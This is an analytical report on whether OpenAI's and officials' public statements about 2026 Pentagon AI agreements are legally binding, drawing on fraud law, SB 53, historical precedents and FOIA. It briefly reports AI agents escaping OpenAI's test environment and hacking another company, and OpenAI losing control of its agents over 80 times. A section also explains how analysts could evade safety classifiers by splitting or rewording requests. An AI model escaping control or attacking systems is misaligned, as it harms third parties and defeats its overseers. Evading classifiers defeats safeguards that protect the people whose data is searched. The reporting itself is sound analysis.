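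An employee who joined or stayed because of a false assurance could sue for fraud under state law. She would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or made it recklessly, that the speaker meant her to act on it, and that she lost something by relying on it. A promise counts as a false statement only if the speaker did not intend to keep it. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that he said had lied about job security and pay to get him to leave a job in New York and move to Los Angeles. California's labor code also provides double damages for people who relocate because of lies about the kind of work they will do. That law might cover an engineer who moved because OpenAI misdescribed the military work she would be doing, but probably not one who moved to work on ChatGPT.

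The memo is a poor basis for a suit. On 2 March Altman was describing wording that the two sides were still completing. Even if they never signed it, a plaintiff would have to prove that he had not expected them to sign. His remark that the government would accept a refusal describes the other side's position, and it would be false if nobody at the Department had agreed to that.

Proving a loss would be harder still. An employee who stayed kept earning her salary, and distress at working for a company with different principles than she thought is not normally a financial loss. Her best evidence would be a job offer with better pay or equity that she turned down because of the assurance.

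### Proving falsity when the contract and its use are secret

The Intercept (2026) told readers in its first coverage of the deal not to expect proof of OpenAI's claims. The lack of proof affects all these routes, but some claims are easier to prove than others.

Whether the fixed-law statement is true depends on a contract that OpenAI holds. A court can order a company to produce its contract and limit who sees it, but getting to that stage is difficult because federal courts require a fraud complaint to state in detail what was false and why. A plaintiff could begin with the published clauses and the conflicting accounts from OpenAI's own staff. The records that The Intercept won in its freedom-of-information suit would add some detail, but the government redacted the most useful parts.

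Testing the claim that mass surveillance "cannot happen" requires evidence of what the system can do and how the Department uses it, and much of that evidence is classified. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can block evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, even in a lawsuit between private parties. Judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without such evidence. Records of OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards may be easier to obtain. Business Law Today warns that plaintiffs can get internal records that contradict a company's public statements about safety.

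The burden of proof also depends on who sues. A California appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false and cannot demand evidence for it. State prosecutors can demand evidence, and the attorney general can investigate before suing.

OpenAI's response to one such investigation suggests that this takes time. In November, the California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The office still learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A request for a classified contract would meet more resistance, probably from the Department as well.

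### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The larger of these companies must also publish a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

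The first ban does not cover statements about surveillance, because spying on millions of Americans does not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires a risk that a single incident of a listed type will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An autonomous weapon might meet it, because the list includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a person did it. But the definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the ban would cover at most a false statement about the risk of an unlawful attack. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California Legislature analysis lists both exceptions among the changes made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

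The second ban could matter more. If OpenAI's framework promised certain safeguards for all its models, and the company removed them for the Department while publicly claiming to follow the framework, the attorney general could sue over that claim. In February, in a dispute that did not involve the military, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). Employees who assess the most serious risks can also report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

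SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might excuse OpenAI from disclosing something. The clause would be a weak excuse for a false statement, because the company could comply with both the contract and the law by saying nothing.

### Suits filed so far

OpenAI already faces many claims that its public assurances were deceptive. Florida sued in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and for fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A plaintiff suing over the military statements might try the same, since Altman made several of them himself. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 more complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI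 of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents.

In November, four nonprofits sued five AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an account of AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, also helped The Intercept obtain the military contract papers.

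Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same incident. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

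No suit over the military statements was publicly known by early December 2026, though a small state court case could have gone unnoticed. California's attorney general is best placed to bring one, because the office is already suing OpenAI under the law that Kasky used and does not have to find a customer who paid because of what the company wrote.

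## Earlier cases in which public assurances and binding text differed

No court is known to have interpreted any of the 2026 military AI agreements. The closest evidence comes from disputes in which officials or executives publicly described a legal text, and the text, or the government's private reading of it, turned out to differ from that description. The public version eventually prevailed in four of the five disputes below, but only one court treated a public statement as binding in itself.

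### Phone records and the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order companies to hand over business records. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Officials described this as an ordinary limit. In 2011 Todd Hinnen, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told a House subcommittee that the government had used the section to get hotel, car rental and credit card records, among others. He said some orders also supported sensitive operations that members had been briefed on separately. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

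Three months later The Guardian published a secret court order requiring Verizon's business division to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day, including local calls. The surveillance court had approved such orders since 2006. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could not know in advance which records would lead to a terrorist. The court did not explain in a full opinion why it accepted this argument until August 2013, after the leak.

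The government therefore collected Americans' phone records under the secret reading for nine years. Only in May 2015 did the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, adopt the ordinary meaning in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a suit the American Civil Liberties Union had brought as a Verizon customer. The court held that Congress had not authorized the program and called the government's interpretation of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". It rejected the argument that Congress had adopted that interpretation by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011, because many members of Congress, and the whole public, had not known about it. That June, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which requires the government to request records by a specific term, such as a phone number. The surveillance court still declined to follow the Second Circuit and let bulk collection continue for a six-month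 transition.

The court relied mainly on the words of a statute, not on the officials' assurances. Judges read a statute's words in their ordinary sense because it applies to everyone. Under section 201 of the *Restatement*, however, a contract term takes the meaning both parties share, even if nobody else would guess it. If OpenAI and the Department had privately agreed that "surveillance" does not include searching purchased data, a court would enforce that meaning over the public one. The ACLU could also sue as a customer whose records the government had taken, whereas people outside a government contract can rarely sue to enforce it, as *Astra* shows.

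### What the Senate heard about the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Nixon administration officials told the Senate that the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defenses covered future technologies such as lasers, as well as existing interceptors and radars. The Senate approved the treaty 88–2.

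The text could support that account, but it left room for argument. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defense systems. Article II defined such a system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A separate agreed statement said that if either side created systems based on "other physical principles", the two sides would discuss limits on them.

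In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to test space-based weapons, adopted a new reading of the treaty. Its national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the agreed statement would have been pointless if Article V already covered such systems. He also argued that the classified record of the negotiations showed that the Soviets had never accepted the stricter reading.

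The Senate's version prevailed without any court involvement. Within days the administration said it considered the broad reading justified but would keep to the narrow one in its testing program. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the classified record and argued in a series of 1987 speeches that it did not support Sofaer. Congress then limited missile defense money to tests that fitted the narrow reading. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

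The Senate also changed its practice in 1988, when it approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval. That understanding would be based first on the text and then on authoritative statements the president's representatives had made to the Senate. A later president could not adopt a different interpretation without the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan objected that such a condition could not change the Constitution's division of powers.

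The condition made official testimony a source of the treaty's meaning, and OpenAI would like its blog posts to play the same role for its contract. But the Senate could impose the condition because the Constitution requires its consent to a treaty. Nobody outside the two parties has to approve a procurement agreement, and the OpenAI customers who read the company's explanation had no vote on the deal. Congress could still copy the Senate's method by making military AI funding conditional on the assurances that Department officials give in hearings. However, Senator Warren complained in a July letter that Congress had not received the substance of the contracts, and without that it has little testimony on which to condition funding.

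The 1972 testimony also did not address the Soviets. Even if the executive owed it to the Senate to follow the narrow reading, the Soviets had not necessarily accepted that reading. Altman's post announcing the OpenAI deal has the same weakness, since a company can make a sincere promise to its users about a term that its counterparty reads differently.

### France and the nuclear tests

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part and kept testing through the next summer.

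While the case was pending, the French president's office announced in a June 1974 communiqué that France would be able to move to underground tests once that summer's series was finished. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing repeated the point at a July press conference, his foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September, and his defense minister spoke to the press about it. France signed no agreement with either country. Its only written commitments were the communiqué and some diplomatic correspondence, which described a plan without expressly accepting a legal duty.

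The court held in December 1974, by nine votes to six, that the statements bound France and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. It reasoned that a state can legally bind itself through a public declaration, spoken or written, if it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the declaration or give anything in return. The court gave great weight to the president's position, because a head of state's public acts are acts of the state. It also said that courts should read such statements narrowly, since they limit a state's freedom.

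In 1995 France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests, and New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The ICJ refused because France's promise, which it had kept, covered only tests in the atmosphere.

France's case is the best precedent for the idea that a public statement can bind its speaker without a contract, but it applies poorly to military contracts. International law has no equivalent of the *Merrill* rule on officials' authority, and a company suing the Department under the Tucker Act needs a contract, so a one-sided declaration would not be enough. That court also had only France's declarations to interpret, with no agreement.

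The ICJ made a similar distinction in *Frontier Dispute* (1986). Burkina Faso relied on a remark that Mali's president had made to a news agency. He had said that Mali would obey an African mediation commission even if it ran the border through his capital. The judges held that the remark did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have signed an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's decision and had not done so. OpenAI and the Department are much closer to Mali and Burkina Faso than to France and its Pacific neighbors, since they were already negotiating a written agreement and amended it within days.

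### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, adding that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that earlier exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. He offered to fix the agreement of any former employee who was worried.

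The written terms were much harsher. Exit documents told departing staff they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. A few days later, Piper reported that the founding papers of the entity that handled employee equity gave the company broad power to cancel units or keep former staff out of share sales, and that Altman's signature was on some of those papers. This does not prove he had read the clauses, but it made his claim of ignorance harder to accept.

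Altman's assurance prevailed because OpenAI changed the terms in writing. Within a week of his post, the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual. CNBC and Bloomberg published parts of the message. Former employees could then rely on a letter sent to them by the company that had the right to enforce the terms.

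Altman's post would have helped her even without the letters. He could speak for OpenAI, the right he was writing about belonged to OpenAI, and he worded the post as a promise to people who had good reason to rely on it. A court might well have treated the post as a waiver, or as a promise enforceable by estoppel.

The most important of these features is that Altman gave up a right belonging to his own company, and a contractor's explanation of a military agreement usually lacks it. When OpenAI writes that the Department cannot use its system for bulk collection, it is trying to give up a right that belongs to the Department. The exit agreements are a closer match for OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, such as keeping control of its safety stack, though only the Department could enforce those promises and it has little reason to. The former employees also held copies of their agreements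 and could give them to a reporter, while hardly anyone who could publicly contradict OpenAI has a copy of the military agreement.

### Hegseth's post about Anthropic

The fifth dispute concerns a threat, and it has produced the only court rulings on a public statement from the 2026 negotiations. On 27 February, a little over an hour after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Pete Hegseth posted on X, directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with the company, and ended with "This decision is final." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post in full.

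Defense One (2026) reported that nobody knew whether the post would lead to a legal designation or was only a negotiating tactic.

The formal documents were much narrower. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. That letter did not mention the post. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a broader 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Department contracts.

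#### What the government's lawyers said

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two posts before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. At a hearing on 24 March, she asked the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, about Hegseth's statement banning commercial activity. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records that Hamilton knew of no statute that allowed the ban and agreed that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He said the Department did not intend to drop contractors for doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that he did not know why Hegseth had made the statement.

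Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action* reports that Lin also asked whether "effective immediately" was false. Hamilton told her to read the phrase together with the previous sentence, in which Hegseth directed the Department to act. But he would not agree to an order blocking the ban, because the Department was still assessing the situation.

The hearing gave contractors clearer guidance than the post had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the court that military contractors could use Claude for their other work, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using it under a general license to write software for a national security system. A lawyer's statement in court is much safer to rely on than a post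 because the judge can hold the government to it.

#### What the courts held

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The government had asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he lacked the power to order it. She refused, and held that the ban was a "final agency action", which companies can challenge in court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

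She ruled this way because the head of the Department had issued the order himself and called it final, the order demanded immediate compliance, and law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Department could also have enforced the ban quietly by giving future contracts to someone else. She also reasoned that if a lack of authority put an order beyond review, courts could never strike one down on that ground. The government had conceded that no statute supported the ban, so Anthropic won on that point.

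Lin thought it was a close call whether Hegseth's instruction to designate the company was also a final action, and she left the question open because the formal designation failed anyway. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions openly. The post was also evidence against the government. Emil Michael wrote the risk analysis one business day after the post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Lin inferred that officials had produced reasons to fit a decision already announced. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation was complete, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

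Anthropic's challenge to the other designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Congress requires for section 4713 cases. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), accepted that Anthropic meant well, but read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

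The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That warning applies to OpenAI, which would need to insist on its own reading of its agreement in a dispute.

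After a judge ruled against the label, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported. He was right, even though the post looked like defiance, because no court had set aside the second designation, made under section 4713.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

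In Lin's view, the broadest part of the post had legal consequences until her March order blocked it. The part that still matters takes effect through a formal determination under a statute. Her ruling would do little to help a company enforce an official's reassuring post. Hegseth lost because he lacked the authority to give an order, whereas the government won in *Merrill* because the farmers were trying to enforce a promise made without authority. Courts also generally send claims that are really about a contract to the Court of Federal Claims, so OpenAI could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce an assurance about its agreement.

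### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Who spoke, and to whom | Speaker's authority | What was in writing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Officials, to Congress and the public | None to change the statute | A public statute and secret court orders | The ordinary meaning won after nine years |
| ABM Treaty | The executive branch, to the Senate before its vote | Yes, to seek the Senate's consent | The treaty and the hearing record | The executive kept to what the Senate had heard |
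| Nuclear tests | France's president and ministers, to the world | Yes, to speak for France | A communiqué and letters, but no agreement | The court held France to its words |
| Exit agreements | OpenAI's chief executive, to former staff and the public | Yes, over OpenAI's own rights | Exit papers, then individual releases | The releases carried out most of the promise |
| Post about Anthropic | The Secretary, to military contractors | For a designation, but not for the ban | The post, then two formal letters | The ban failed; one designation fell and one stands |

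In each case where a public assurance held, it limited the party that made it. France gave up its own tests, OpenAI gave up its claim on employees' equity, and the executive branch was held to its own account of the treaty. No party's public description of a text bound the other party in any of the five cases. That counts against treating the fixed-law, NSA and bulk-data statements as binding on the Department, because in all of them OpenAI is describing limits on the other party.

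By the same logic, Michael's post denying that the Department spied on Americans' communications could count for more than anything OpenAI wrote, because he was describing the Department's own conduct. But France's president could commit France, and nobody has shown that Michael could commit the Department. The ICJ also read France's statements narrowly, which suggests that a court would add little to what Michael wrote.

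The audience for an assurance mattered when it had power. Senators could withhold money, and OpenAI's former employees could publish the documents and embarrass a company that needed to recruit. The phone records program lasted so long partly because the people who heard the assurances could not see the orders. Most readers of OpenAI's blog cannot see the contracts either. Congress could be in a stronger position if it obtained them.

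Written assurances helped most when the party giving something up sent them to the people who would rely on them, as OpenAI did with its letters to former staff. For the NSA statement, the equivalent would be a letter from the agreements officer, made part of the agreement as Glendale's papers were in *Winstar*. Without such a letter, *Frontier Dispute* and *McAbee* both weigh against OpenAI, because judges are reluctant to find a promise in one party's statement when both parties could easily have signed one.

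## What public statements change without a court ruling

Most disputes over these agreements will probably never reach a judge, because much of the use is classified and a company may have no financial loss to claim if the Department crosses its red line. Public statements have still had effects, most clearly when criticism of OpenAI's explanation led the company and the Department to agree on new contract wording within three days of its announcement.

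### How criticism led to the 2 March wording

OpenAI made its critics' work easier by publishing part of the contract, because anyone could then compare the clauses with the company's red lines. The clauses matched the red lines least well on data that agencies buy from brokers.

Much of the pressure came from inside the company. Many employees had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it". His post drew nearly 500,000 views. Nolan reported that some staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. After a weekend of trying to answer thousands of questions on X, Altman conceded in a post to staff that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

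The Department had its own reasons to agree. It had just broken with Anthropic, and Axios judged that the OpenAI deal was also at risk unless the two sides dealt with surveillance. Officials had also been assuring the public that they did not intend to spy on Americans, so they may have seen a written limit on doing so as a minor concession. A Pentagon official then used the change against Anthropic, telling Axios that the Department would "always come to the table for reasonable discussion".

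Tillipman attributes the amendment to the backlash, not to any formal legal or governance review. Altman's explanation supports her account. He said the company wanted to make the point about civil liberties especially clear because "there was so much focus on this."

The new wording covered purchased data but not weapons, and it did not add the fixed-law statement or the NSA statement to the published contract text. It also gave OpenAI no published right to audit the Department's use or suspend the service after a breach, and it protects only "U.S. persons and nationals".

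Public pressure has not worked as well since. When Google signed its classified agreement in April, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. Nothing public suggests that Google reopened its terms. Google had published no clauses and promised little, so critics could not point to the kind of contradiction that embarrassed OpenAI. The Department was also no longer rushing to replace Anthropic.

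In the March change, the parties tightened a secret contract over a weekend. They could loosen it just as quickly, and the public would have no text to compare.

### Enforcing a public reading through the safety stack

A company can enforce its reading of a contract without a court ruling if it can build that reading into its product. If OpenAI set a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, to block any bulk search of Americans' location records, its bulk-data statement would describe what the system does, whatever "unconstrained monitoring" means in law. The Department would then have to persuade OpenAI to lift the block before it could run the search. With only the contract to rely on, OpenAI would have to go to court after the search had happened.

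OpenAI says it can do this because it runs and updates its own classifiers. Google is in a weaker position because it reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings on request.

Tillipman doubts that the Department will tolerate the safety stack. Hegseth's January memo demanded "any lawful use" wording and also directed officials to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads the second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so by her reading the Department would rather not use a model that refuses a lawful request.

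Competition makes it riskier for OpenAI to refuse the Department's requests. Altman told staff in March that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Department "We'll do whatever you want". If he is right, every refusal gives the Department a reason to move the work to a more compliant supplier.

Classifiers also have a technical limit that Tillipman does not discuss. A classifier receives a request and perhaps some of the data, but that input may not include where the data came from or why an analyst wants the answer. A request to find people who visit the same address every week looks much the same whether the data covers Tehran or a U.S. city. An analyst could also split one large search into hundreds of small ones or reword a request until it passes, and the published clauses do not forbid either.

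It is also uncertain how much a company can see of classified use. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept notes that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. OpenAI may have a better view because it runs its own cloud deployment and has cleared staff working with the military, while some of Claude's military use went through Palantir's platform. But the public can rely only on OpenAI's own account of how well its monitoring works, and the company could relax its safeguards without telling anyone.

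### Terminating, and what the Department could do in return

OpenAI could also terminate the contract, though its right to do so depends on unpublished terms. Tillipman has further doubts, because termination withdraws the technology altogether and does nothing about a forbidden use that has already happened.

She also questions whether the government would let a supplier go. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Later events make that believable. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, despite Hegseth's ban, US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. At the end of April the Department was still using Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court.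 If the Department was that slow to give up a supplier it wanted to drop, it would probably resist losing one it wanted to keep.

The government can also punish a company that resists. Anthropic had only refused new terms, yet it received two supply chain designations, one of which is still in effect. OpenAI publicly opposed designating Anthropic, but it now knows that refusing terms can lead to a designation.

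The Department also has ordinary options, such as declining to extend an agreement, ending one for its own convenience if the terms allow, or sending new work elsewhere. The May agreements with eight companies made this easier, and the Department said they would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. With more suppliers available, a company's threat to leave gives it less leverage than it did in early March.

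#### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI discovers that the Department is running bulk searches of purchased location data on Americans. OpenAI thinks the contract forbids this, but the Department disagrees.

If OpenAI stays, there is a 40% chance that the searches become public, which would cost it $150 million in lost customers and staff, so the expected cost of staying is $60 million. If OpenAI terminates, it gives up $10 million in future profit. If a court then decides that the contract allowed the searches, OpenAI had no right to leave and owes $200 million in damages. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the Department retaliates against OpenAI for leaving, whoever wins in court, and that this would cost OpenAI $400 million. That adds $40 million to the expected cost of terminating.

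| Chance that OpenAI loses in court | Expected cost of terminating | Same, with the risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $30 million | $70 million |
| 25% | $60 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $110 million | $150 million |

If there is no risk of retaliation, leaving is cheaper than staying as long as OpenAI's chance of losing is below 25%. With a 10% risk of retaliation, leaving is cheaper only if the chance of losing is below 5%, and few lawyers would tell a client the chance was that low when the wording is as loose as "unconstrained monitoring". If the risk of retaliation doubled to 20%, leaving would cost at least $90 million, so staying would be cheaper even if OpenAI were certain to win.

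A public promise helps by making it more expensive to stay, whereas better contract wording helps by lowering the chance of losing. If OpenAI had told customers that such surveillance "cannot happen", exposure might cost it $250 million instead of $150 million, raising the expected cost of staying to $100 million. OpenAI would then do better to leave if its chance of losing were below 25%, even with the original 10% risk of retaliation. The promise gives OpenAI no new right against the Department, but it makes a threat to leave more believable.

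The promise also creates a worse incentive. A company that would lose so much if the promise were shown to be broken has a reason not to look closely at what its customer is doing, or to keep quiet about what it finds.

The example leaves out legal fees and the people whose records the Department searched. If the agreement lets either side leave on notice, OpenAI would owe no damages, and its chance of losing in court would hardly matter. OpenAI could also refuse the particular searches and keep the contract, which would usually cost less than leaving, so the safety stack is likely to matter more in practice than the right to terminate.

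### When an official's words can open a secret file

Public statements can also affect how much of a contract the government may keep secret. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Three of these protect classified information (Exemption 1), information that another statute protects (Exemption 3), and confidential commercial information (Exemption 4). The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out parts of the AI contracts.

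Under the doctrine of official acknowledgment, an agency cannot use an exemption to withhold information it has already officially disclosed. The requester must identify an earlier disclosure that is as specific as the information requested, matches it, and was made through an official and documented channel.

A dispute over one of President Trump's tweets shows how hard this standard is to meet. In July 2017 the Washington Post reported that he had ended a covert CIA program to arm Syrian rebels. Trump replied on Twitter that the paper had fabricated the facts about his ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The next day, the New York Times asked the CIA for its records on the program. The agency answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Times sued, arguing that the president had already confirmed the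 program.

The Second Circuit ruled for the CIA by two votes to one. Judge Walker (2020), in *The New York Times, et al., v. Central Intelligence Agency*, wrote that Trump's remarks were not specific enough and did not match what the Times had requested. The tweet did not mention the CIA, and in an interview a day later Trump said the decision was "made by people, not me". Even if his remarks revealed that a program existed, they did not reveal whether the CIA held particular records about it. The court also rejected the argument that he had declassified the program by accident, because even a president has to follow established procedures to declassify information.

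Walker relied on an earlier case about Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer. The agency's personnel department had sent her a signed letter on CIA letterhead giving her dates of service, and a member of Congress had published it in the Congressional Record. The court still held that the CIA had not officially disclosed the dates. It reasoned that anything short of a formal disclosure leaves "lingering doubts" that are worth protecting.

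Chief Judge Katzmann dissented. He thought even one statement by a president, who runs the whole executive branch, may be enough, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *NY Times v. CIA* (2020). The D.C. Circuit sided with the majority the next year, holding that the same tweet did not acknowledge whether the CIA had any records, according to the Department's *Leopold v. CIA* (2021).

If a president's tweet was not enough, Emil Michael's posts about the AI agreements are unlikely to be, since they described what the Department does without quoting any clause. OpenAI's blog post is even weaker under this test, because a contractor does not speak for an agency. The Department's 1 May announcement is official, so the Department could hardly refuse to confirm that the eight agreements exist, but the only term it disclosed was "lawful operational use".

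Several rulings collected in the Department of Justice's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure* suggest that the government may be able to withhold related information after disclosing part of it. In 2017 a judge held that the FBI had not given up its right to secrecy by testifying in general terms about its deal with a company that had helped it unlock a suspected terrorist's phone. In a 2013 case, the government could withhold documents explaining an agreement it had already published. By that reasoning, even if the Pentagon published OpenAI's whole contract, it might be able to withhold the emails that show how the negotiators understood it.

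Officials sometimes disclose so much that the government can no longer keep related documents secret. In 2014 the Second Circuit ordered the release of the legal analysis in a secret government memo, after senior officials had repeatedly defended the program as lawful and the government had made public nearly all of the reasoning. Something similar could happen here if Department lawyers began explaining clause by clause why their use of a model was lawful. Courts keep the test strict partly so that officials will not stop talking altogether. One appeals court reasoned that the CIA would stop making small disclosures if each one opened its files.

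A company's statements could matter more under Exemption 4, because a business can hardly claim that text on its own website is confidential. FOIA Wiki's *Waiver and Prior Disclosure* quotes a court that doubted whether commercial information should stay protected after someone had faxed it to every importer in the region. For OpenAI, this argument would cover only the paragraphs it has already published, so it would not make any new text public.

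### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The public has learned more about these contracts from a FOIA lawsuit than from any official's remarks. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed documents, not drafts, but the papers it received still included the disputed version of P00003, a modification of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. That version includes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in its definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI was to test and refine for national security uses. The document did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

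Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That would contradict OpenAI's public claim that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards for national security work.

The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that this was the signed version withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Then Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, called The Intercept and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document could be a draft but was not sure. He promised to explain fully how officials had come to release it, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the correct document would follow but gave no definite date.

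OpenAI says it had the phrase taken out of a draft, which is plausible, since negotiators often strike out each other's wording. But none of the released documents is labeled a draft, and the lawyer first said this one was final. The Department's denial covers only "active" contracts, so an earlier modification that has since been replaced could have contained the phrase. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but the document's wording and the government's reversal do not depend on its opinion of the company.

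The classified amendment of 27 February could have settled the matter, but the government redacted all of its text on Mission Models and its entire "System Oversight" section, which may contain the rules on OpenAI's monitoring. The Intercept had not yet received Google's and xAI's classified agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI won an oversight section that its rivals did not.

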